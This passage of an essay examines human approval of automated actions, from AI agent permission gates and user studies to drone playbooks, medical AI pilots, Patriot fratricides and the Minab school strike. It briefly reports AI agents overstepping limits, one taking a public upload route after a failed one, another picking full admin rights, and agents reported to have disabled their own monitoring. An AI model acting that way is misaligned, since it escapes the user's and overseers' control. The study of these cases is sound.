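| A plan: visit the four sites in order along a given route | Every leg of the flight | Whether the drone may leave the route or skip a site |
| A routine: "photograph these four sites" | The goal and the usual method | How much risk or delay the goal is worth |
| A standing rule: detours of under five minutes inside the assigned area | Any short detour | What to do if the only safe detour takes six minutes |

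The operator keeps control of any decision still open if the drone holds and asks about it. Otherwise, the software acts on a guess about what the operator would have wanted.

### When a plan stops fitting

A strict gate checks each action against the approved plan and sends any action the plan doesn't cover to the approver. This can bring back many of the requests that the plan was supposed to replace. If each step has a 5% chance of needing something the plan didn't mention, about 40% of ten-step plans will go back to the approver at least once.

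A looser approval requirement lets the agent solve such problems by itself. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The auto-mode classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. A user who had approved the step "upload the report" would not have decided whether a public site was acceptable.

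The agent can include fallbacks in the plan for the approver to review. But adding one fallback for each step of a ten-step plan doubles what the approver has to read and covers only the failures the agent foresaw. A simpler rule is that the agent stops when a step fails and the alternative would send data somewhere new, spend more money or do something the user can't undo.

### Why users reject more plans than prompts

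Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Anthropic suggests that users examine plans more closely. They may, since one plan at the start of a task is easier to take seriously than the fiftieth request to run a command, but the gap could also arise without closer reading.

A plan contains more to object to than a single step does. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any one step, and the steps are independent, they will object to something in about 39% of 16-step plans, even if they are no more careful with plans than with single steps.

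Users may also reject a plan simply to revise it. A user who prefers a different design loses little by sending back a sound plan before work starts, but refusing a command halfway through a task interrupts work they have already asked for. People who see plans may also be more cautious than other users to begin with, or may use plans mainly for difficult tasks.

Like approval rates, these rejection rates don't show how many errors users let through. An experimenter could measure this by planting the same error in a plan for some users and in a single prompt for others. Even a careful reader of plans would miss some errors, because the agent can later carry out a sensible step, such as "remove the old test files", with a command that deletes the wrong folder.

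### Calling a play

A sports coach can call a play by name because the players already know their parts. The players then adjust the details to the other team. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applies this idea to drones and other unmanned vehicles. The operator calls a play, and the software works out how the vehicles will carry it out.

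Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that this kind of delegation needs a hierarchical model of tasks that the person and the machine share. The play "search the valley" might consist of flying there, dividing up the area, scanning it and reporting what the drones find. Dividing up the area involves choosing which drone covers which part. The operator can call the whole play and leave the rest to the software, or go down a level and assign the drones personally. Miller and Parasuraman built a prototype for planning drone missions this way. Later, the US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of a prototype control station in which operators could choose a type of play and a location, and the software determined the other details.

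Calling a play reverses the usual order of consent, because the operator proposes the action and the machine fills in the details. The operator's consent covers those details only if the software's definition of the play matches the operator's understanding of it. If the operator thinks "search" means looking from a distance, but the software's version includes flying low over houses, the operator has authorised something they didn't intend.

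Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues tested a simple version of Playbook in three experiments, reported in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (2005). Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against a team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, they could use plays, steer robots by setting points on a map, or do both.

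In the first experiment, the interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, although their workload rose slightly. This suggests that someone who delegates a task benefits from an easy way to step in when the play doesn't fit the situation.

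The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract the operator's commands could be and whether one play could cover several robots. The more flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight, possibly because operators had too little time to choose among their options, let alone correct individual robots. The experiments measured success in a game, so they don't show whether people would notice a play that was about to do harm.

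### Limits of place, time, money and data

A standing rule needs limits that the gate can check. Limits on place and time are the easiest to check, because the gate can compare a drone's position with a boundary on a map, and an expiry date with a clock. An expiry date also keeps a rule from outlasting its purpose, so a rule that lets an agent book hotels for a conference should expire when the conference ends.

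For money, the earlier payment formulas can supply the limits. With the same error rate, benefit and costs as in that example, the best rule depends on the possible loss and on the approver's catch rate:

| Catch rate | Allow if the possible loss is | Ask if it is | Never allow if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Under $445 | $445 to $4,455 | Over $4,455 |
| 13.6% | Under about $1,640 | About $1,640 to $2,580 | Over about $2,580 |

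With the weaker approver, the company should let the machine make more payments without asking and should prohibit more payments outright. A real company would also adjust the benefit for the size of the payment, because larger payments usually bring larger benefits.

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. Under a $445 limit, 30 wrong payments of $400 would lose $12,000, so the gate also needs a limit on the running total for the day or the task. The drone's detours need a total limit too, because 12 detours of just under five minutes each can add almost an hour to the flight.

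Data limits are the hardest to enforce. In the invoice example, a rule restricting the agent to certain folders and recipients would not have kept the forbidden rows from the auditor.

The arms manufacturer BAE Systems describes similar limits for drones. Its *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) proposes a layer of fixed rules that checks every action before a drone carries it out, whether the action is a quick tactical reaction or a step in a long-term plan. The layer would enforce geographical boundaries, safety policies and rules of engagement, and check for human authorisation. In the company's example, an operator tells a team of drones to find air-defence systems in an area, recommend the safest way to neutralise them and move into position. The drones do this and then stop, because they aren't authorised to decide whether to strike.

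This is a manufacturer's description of a design, with no test results. The boundary in the example is also unusually clear, because a strike is easy to distinguish from surveillance. BAE Systems compares the drones to human operators, who know when changed circumstances mean they should consult a superior, but a layer of fixed rules can detect only the changes its designers wrote into it. If they wrote no rule about civilians gathering near the drones' waiting position, such a gathering won't trigger a request for approval.

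### Standing rules against approval of every action

Yan compared standing rules with two other permission systems in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day, which included sorting email and getting to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget.

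One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and sending ten to the user, including all seven excess actions. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

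| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer excess actions than approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They blocked 14.5 points fewer than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% but did not reliably reduce total time. They would probably save more time over weeks of use, since people would set most rules only once.

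The rules left most decisions to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 excess actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, which was most of the 148 excess actions that ran.

Automated review had the same weakness. Although the model sent every excess action to the user, the best result a filter could achieve, users approved 46% of them.

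### Were the approvals mistakes?

Yan counted an action as excess if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, whether or not the participant objected to it. Most people in every group who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight approved it:

| Excess action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
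| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The percentages are shares of the people who received a prompt. Many participants probably thought the call was useful, so their approval is hard to describe as a failure of oversight. If the call is excluded, the published counts imply that people blocked about 68% of excess actions when every action needed their approval, 60% with automated review and 45% with standing rules. Including the call therefore lowered all three results but doesn't explain the gap between them.

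The approval rates in the last column may be higher partly because people who had set "never" received no prompts. This can't explain why standing rules blocked less overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules stopped. People who had set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the dangerous cases, but the study didn't test this.

Assignment was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited more people only for standing rules, to bring that group closer in size to the others. Of the 35 participants with standing rules, 19 came from this later round. Among the 94 people randomly assigned at first, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points between standing rules and approval of every action, and 19.0 between standing rules and automated review. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, although only 16 of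 those 94 people used standing rules.

Participants received $10 for about 11 minutes of work. The assistant had no access to their real money or messages, and they might be more careful with their own bank records. On the other hand, they saw at most 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire of them.

### Rules that decide too little or too much

Both actions in the private-information category were excess, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of excess actions, about the same as with automated review.

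The participants couldn't have known this when they set their rules, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it relied on their later judgement, which was sometimes more lenient. Before the task, Yan had asked participants about examples similar to the later actions. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an example, then set a rule of "ask" and received a request for the matching action. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have had good reasons to change their minds, but their earlier answers gave them no protection.

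Programmers often make the opposite mistake. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing certain typed commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow anything that runs through a program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These users face many more prompts than Yan's participants did, so they have a stronger reason to write a rule that stops the prompts.

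More specific rules could avoid both problems. Yan suggests that a system could detect when a user repeatedly approves messages to one person and offer to allow future messages to that person without asking. It would still ask about new recipients. The user should have to confirm the new rule, because *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue. Yan also suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. This replaces consent with a chance to veto, so it suits moving an email to the trash better than sending one to a client.

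The interface could also show people what a rule would do before they choose it. For "ask", it could list typical actions that would need their approval and estimate how many prompts they would get.

### Relaxing consent in stages

An organisation can start with approval of every action and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the programme has three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them:

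1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

Only in the first stage must a physician approve each prescription in advance. From the second stage on, a physician can correct a mistake but can't prevent it, so a patient might already have started the wrong treatment. People then consent only to a class of actions, by approving in advance the treatment pathways the system can choose from. The system bases its choice on photographs of the face and structured clinical data. It treats only adults, prescribes only topical treatments, and excludes severe acne. These limits keep the possible harm small, which is the best argument for relaxing approval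 here.

The number of patients is a weaker argument. Even if physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If one prescription in 1,000 contained a serious error, the first 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including one, and the first 500 about a 39% chance. These figures assume that physicians notice every error.

Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Any approval rate depends on both how good the recommendations are and how carefully reviewers check them, and a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the system was wrong. The evidence would be stronger if reviewers wrote their own prescription before seeing the system's.

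An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The longer first stage makes sense because a mistake with drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression could do more harm than an unsuitable acne cream. Unlike a first prescription, a renewal has the safeguard that a clinician has already chosen the drug for that patient.

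Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after five months, Doctronic's system had generally agreed with physicians. But the sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians made the assessments. Utah has since started an independent review, and physicians were still approving the system's work at the time of the report.

Moving to the next stage should depend on the errors reviewers find and on tests of how well they find them. A new version of the model, a new drug or a different group of patients makes the earlier evidence less relevant, so the system should then return to approval of every prescription until there is enough new evidence. Nolla's pilot runs for one year, until 5 October 2027, so someone will at least have to reconsider the arrangement then.

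A state's consent may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones. She asks whether the Nolla system is a medical device that needed federal permission before the pilot began.

### How far an instruction stretches

Most advance consent to AI agents is less formal than a prescribing programme. A user gives an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent treats it as permission to do whatever seems necessary to carry it out. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight has presumably agreed to let it enter their name on the airline's website, but it is less clear whether they have also agreed to let it search their private messages for a passport number.

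At Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

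A list of technical permissions isn't enough to settle such cases. The agent in the billing example was able to assign the administrative role, but the user hadn't asked it to. *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Practitioners were generally more comfortable allowing limited, low-risk access than destructive actions, access to sensitive data or anything outside the task.

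One cautious approach lets an instruction cover the ordinary steps of a task but requires a new request for any step that adds a recipient, a source of private data, a power or an irreversible effect that the user didn't mention. This would have stopped the billing agent. It would also produce unnecessary requests, because people leave out many details they would happily accept. Users can avoid some of these requests by stating limits at the start, which greatly reduced out-of-scope actions in Yang and colleagues' tests.

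A refusal can be as ambiguous as an instruction. If a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, they may object to that command or to losing the files. An agent that assumes they object only to the command might delete the files one by one instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. When a user rules out an approach, the gate could add a "never" rule for the rest of the task, so that the agent can't reach the same result with a different command.

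## Human approval in collision avoidance, air defence and targeting

Some machines have to act before anyone could answer a request for approval. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began using in 2014, takes over the controls without first getting the pilot's approval when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

### Fighters that pull up by themselves

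The system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over only when any further delay would use up the safety margin between that path and the ground.

A simplified calculation shows why an automatic ground-collision avoidance system can't wait for a pilot's approval. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second. In a hard pull-up, it follows a curve with a radius of about 1,600 metres and loses roughly 470 metres of height before it is level. Each second of delay adds another 177 metres to that loss. If the pilot took five seconds to answer a request, the system would have to make it almost 900 metres above the height where an automatic pull-up would start. Many steep dives at that height are deliberate, so pilots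 would get requests during ordinary practice attacks and might soon switch the system off.

The engineers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Two marks on the pilot's display move toward each other in the last few seconds before a recovery. The pilot can pull up first, or interrupt the recovery with a switch on the control stick. The system is therefore a form of management by exception with a very short veto window.

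A pilot who has passed out can neither use the window nor answer a request for consent. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, was calling on the student to recover when the system pulled the aircraft up. When the pilot doesn't respond in such a case, the only safe default is for the system to act, because missing a necessary pull-up kills the pilot and an unnecessary one usually does little harm.

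By the early 2020s, the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. The company benefits from a high number, but the evidence for each case is fairly direct, since flight data can show whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground. The system can't help if the engine fails or the aircraft no longer responds to its controls.

### Airliner collision warnings

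Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks other aircraft through their transponders. It first alerts the crew to nearby traffic. If the danger grows, it gives an instruction such as "climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend.

The pilot normally flies the manoeuvre, which puts TCAS at level 4 of the older automation scale. Its designers allow the pilot about five seconds to respond. They can allow this long because the warning comes much earlier than in the F-16 and airliners rarely fly towards each other deliberately.

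When the manoeuvre is left to the pilot, the pilot can also choose the wrong one. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, and all 71 people on board died. TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their own TCAS and also descended. German investigators found that the international rules for conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory.

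The rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilot still moves the controls but has much less freedom to disagree. On the A380 and some later aircraft, Airbus lets the autopilot fly the avoidance manoeuvre, and the pilot can disconnect the autopilot.

### Two ways to fire a Patriot missile

The Patriot air-defence system defends against aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies an object and recommends whether to engage it, but an operator must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the computer fires at objects that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it.

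The automatic mode is meant for missiles that leave very little time to respond, especially when several arrive together. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's defence laboratory give the defence of a small area against incoming weapons as an example of a task that may be too fast for people to supervise in real time. In such cases, they write, it may only be feasible for people to exercise control in advance.

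During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March, and both of its crew died. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry published these findings in 2004:

1. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could contact headquarters only by radio through another battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
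2. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It used broad criteria that covered many such missiles instead of the particular threat from Iraq.
3. The battery's radio query, which asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no valid reply. The Tornado's encrypted identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler method.
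4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed that a missile was coming towards them, and they fired.

The crew had trained to recognise general types of threat, but not to spot false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But they thought a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless.

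On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. US Central Command found that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) reports that the battery was in automatic mode but its launchers were on standby. When a ballistic missile appeared to be approaching, headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the computer then fired without a further command.

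In the first case the crew approved the shot, and in the second, by Scharre's account, the order to get ready had the effect of an approval. Semi-automatic mode would have given the second crew one more chance to refuse, but it might not have saved the aircraft, because the operators would still have seen a missile on their screens. The crew that fired on the Tornado had that chance, but almost everything they knew about the object came from the computer that had misclassified it.

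In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic, that its operators had learned to trust the software, and that the identification equipment often performed badly. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

The board also pointed out the many chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every flight could have encountered every unit, there were about 2.5 million possible encounters, so an error rate of one in a million would produce two or three mistakes. There were three serious ones, counting an incident in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot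 was defending. Because friendly flights so far outnumbered these missiles, a missile warning needed very strong evidence behind it.

### What Maven does

The US military's Maven Smart System helps people decide what to attack, often well before the attack, whereas a Patriot crew defends against something already in the air. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical sequence. AI models mark possible targets in satellite or drone images with yellow boxes. The user selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack. Analysts are responsible for reviewing the AI's labels.

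Maven also combines data that analysts used to collect from separate systems. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Pentagon project behind it, said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the US strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, confirmed in March that Maven had collected information on enemy positions, identified the best-placed unit for a strike and generated plans of attack. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but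 its exercise figures cover performance and staffing, not how often either cell chose a wrong target.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Other counts differ, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

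The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images show that it was walled off at some point between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The Pentagon has said little about the strike. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In May the head of Central Command, Brad Cooper, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). By 23 October the Pentagon had neither published its findings nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus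 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

In September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. That rules out the possibility that a missile aimed at the base missed, but doesn't establish that the people who chose the building knew it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

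Everything else about how the school became a target comes from the press, mostly from unnamed sources:

- The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, as Futurism relates.
- The Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's systems did not share data, according to The Decoder.
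- Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack. Some staff at Central Command had placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. EconoTimes summarises the investigation, which did not report that the software had ordered the attack.

In March, before Bloomberg's report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed people rather than AI. They said that the base was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

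In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported that Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, says there is no evidence that its product was at fault. Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. By October the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's AI, according to a Palantir executive quoted in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026).

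These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People may have left a wrong label in the records, and Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation. Maven could then have worked as intended and still made the error harder to notice, because a recommendation looks like independent evidence even when it only repeats an old record. Staff who accepted it for that reason would be showing automation bias. Whether this happened at Minab will remain unproven until the Pentagon publishes what the reviewers saw.

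### What a person could check at that pace

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. In that time, a person could confirm that the coordinates match the building in the record and that the chosen weapon is suitable, but could hardly find out what the building is now used for.

But the reviewers at Central Command may have had much longer than 86 seconds. Several people can work at once, and the review of a fixed target begins before the attack. Albergotti reports that people normally check such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. It is not clear whether anyone asked for this comparison for the Minab target.

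Suppose a proper check of each target, including comparing images and searching public sources, takes 30 minutes. A thousand targets would then take 500 hours of work, which 21 people could do in two 12-hour shifts each. If a cell of 20 people, each working 12 hours, had to prepare and review all the targets on the first day, it would have about 14 minutes of one person's time per target for everything, including choosing weapons. The Pentagon has not said how many reviewers it had.

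A building that has stood in the same place for years can therefore be reviewed carefully even during a fast campaign, provided there are people to review it. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the school, and it linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

Reviewers also need the right evidence. The new wall and separate entrance were visible in satellite images, but a reviewer who saw only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt it. That reviewer could examine every target carefully and still miss almost all of these errors. With a mobile missile launcher, the images are recent, but the reviewer may have only minutes before it moves.

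Faster targeting also increases the number of errors that nobody catches. If 1% of targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, 1,000 strikes in a day include five on wrong targets. At 100 strikes a day, the same rates would produce one wrong strike every two days. If a system makes attacks ten times as frequent, the error rate after review must fall to a tenth to keep the daily number of mistakes the same.

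### What US policy requires

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise that judgement by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate, then letting it select its own targets.

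The directive does set conditions for that judgement. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, notes that trained operators must be able to easily understand the weapon, see its status and follow clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use. Supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, which allows for an automatic mode like Patriot's.

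Maven is mostly outside the directive's strictest rules because it is software that recommends targets, not a weapon that selects and attacks them. The person who accepts the recommendation makes the selection, at least formally. The laws of war and the military's own targeting procedures still apply, but no special review of autonomous weapons would have examined whether Maven's users could judge its recommendations at wartime speed.

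Burak Oktenli, whose proposal to abort unapproved strikes was discussed earlier, makes a related complaint in his Modern War Institute article. He argues that the policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism to ensure that a person exercises it before a weapon finishes acting.

### Should a person approve every attack?

States have debated autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. Many want a new treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross supports this approach and would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. It would limit what the others can target, and where and for how long they can be used. Russia says existing law is enough, and the United States has preferred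 non-binding measures.

Boardman and McNeish quote Britain's policy of opposing systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". This wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack, because a designer or commander could provide that involvement beforehand.

Calls for such approval go back to at least 2013, when Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" and applied it to "individual attacks". By 2025 the Geneva group was using "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood suggests that some states had come to see the earlier term as too political, although the underlying idea survived. States can agree on the newer phrase more easily, partly because it leaves open which contexts call for approval.

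The best argument for approving each attack is that circumstances change. Civilians may shelter in a building after a commander has released the weapon, or soldiers may surrender. The laws of war require attackers to call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, so someone must be able to notice these changes. Separate approvals can also stop an error from spreading. If a faulty rule makes a weapon treat school buses as military vehicles, a person who looks at each target can stop it after the first bus, while a person who approved only the rule may not find out until after the tenth.

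Wood makes the best case on the other side, arguing that people can control a weapon by setting limits in advance, even if nobody can supervise it after release. His example is a smart thermostat that learns to keep an office comfortable for its owner. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat lowers the temperature, although a visiting colleague with a medical condition needs the room warm. Wood argues that even if the owner can change the setting only early in the morning, the thermostat is still under the owner's control, and the mistake is the owner's for not thinking of the colleague.

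He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will in this way from systems that people use to offload it. A naval commander who lets a weapon fire on its own for ten minutes at missiles approaching a ship has already decided what it should attack and why. Requiring approval of each shot might get the crew killed without adding any useful judgement. Approval can also be meaningless, since an operator may press the button without understanding the situation or the machine.

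The thermostat example works because the owner already knew about the visit. If the colleague decides to come at noon, the owner did nothing wrong in the morning but can no longer adjust the temperature. Limits on time and place reduce such surprises much more effectively over open sea than in a town. Wood also assumes that the people using the weapon are trying to obey the law.

Approval of each attack is therefore most useful where civilians may be present and the approver gets current evidence not selected by the machine. It may be useless against a missile that is seconds away. The Minab strike is weak evidence for either side of the debate, because by most accounts people made the final decision, but apparently without the evidence that would have changed it.

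### When the approver could not have known

If the person who approved the Minab strike had read the record carefully, followed every procedure and had no sign that the building was a school, it would be hard to blame them for the deaths. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for arrangements in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. They warn that such a person can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they could barely influence, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

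They also list six dimensions of real control: freedom of choice, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. The crew that shot down the Tornado were free to hold fire and had about a minute to decide, but their responsibility was small because they understood neither the situation nor how easily the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

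Criminal law generally reaches a similar result. A person who honestly and reasonably mistakes a school for a military building lacks the knowledge or intent that most war crimes require. But a mistake is reasonable only if the person took proper care. An approver who knows that the record is ten years old, or that nobody has checked it, has reason to doubt it and should refuse the strike or ask for a new check.

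The duty to take care also applies to those who plan attacks. Human Rights Watch (2026) thinks the United States appears not to have met its obligation to take all feasible precautions against harming civilians at Minab. Which precautions were feasible depends on what the whole military could have found out. Information about the school was online, and an analyst had reportedly noted the changes at the site, so the military could have known about the school even if the person who approved the attack could not.

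Officials told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error", regardless of what the investigation found about AI. The error could have been made by those who failed to update the record, the officials who cut the civilian-harm team, or the commanders who wanted more targets than their staff could check. If Maven displayed the old label without its date, its designers and the officials who accepted the display would share the responsibility. Under international law, the state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

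To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know who approved, what was on the screen, how old the information was, how long the approver had to decide, and what happened to people who refused to approve earlier targets. If the system records only the approval, the last person in the process is the easiest to blame.
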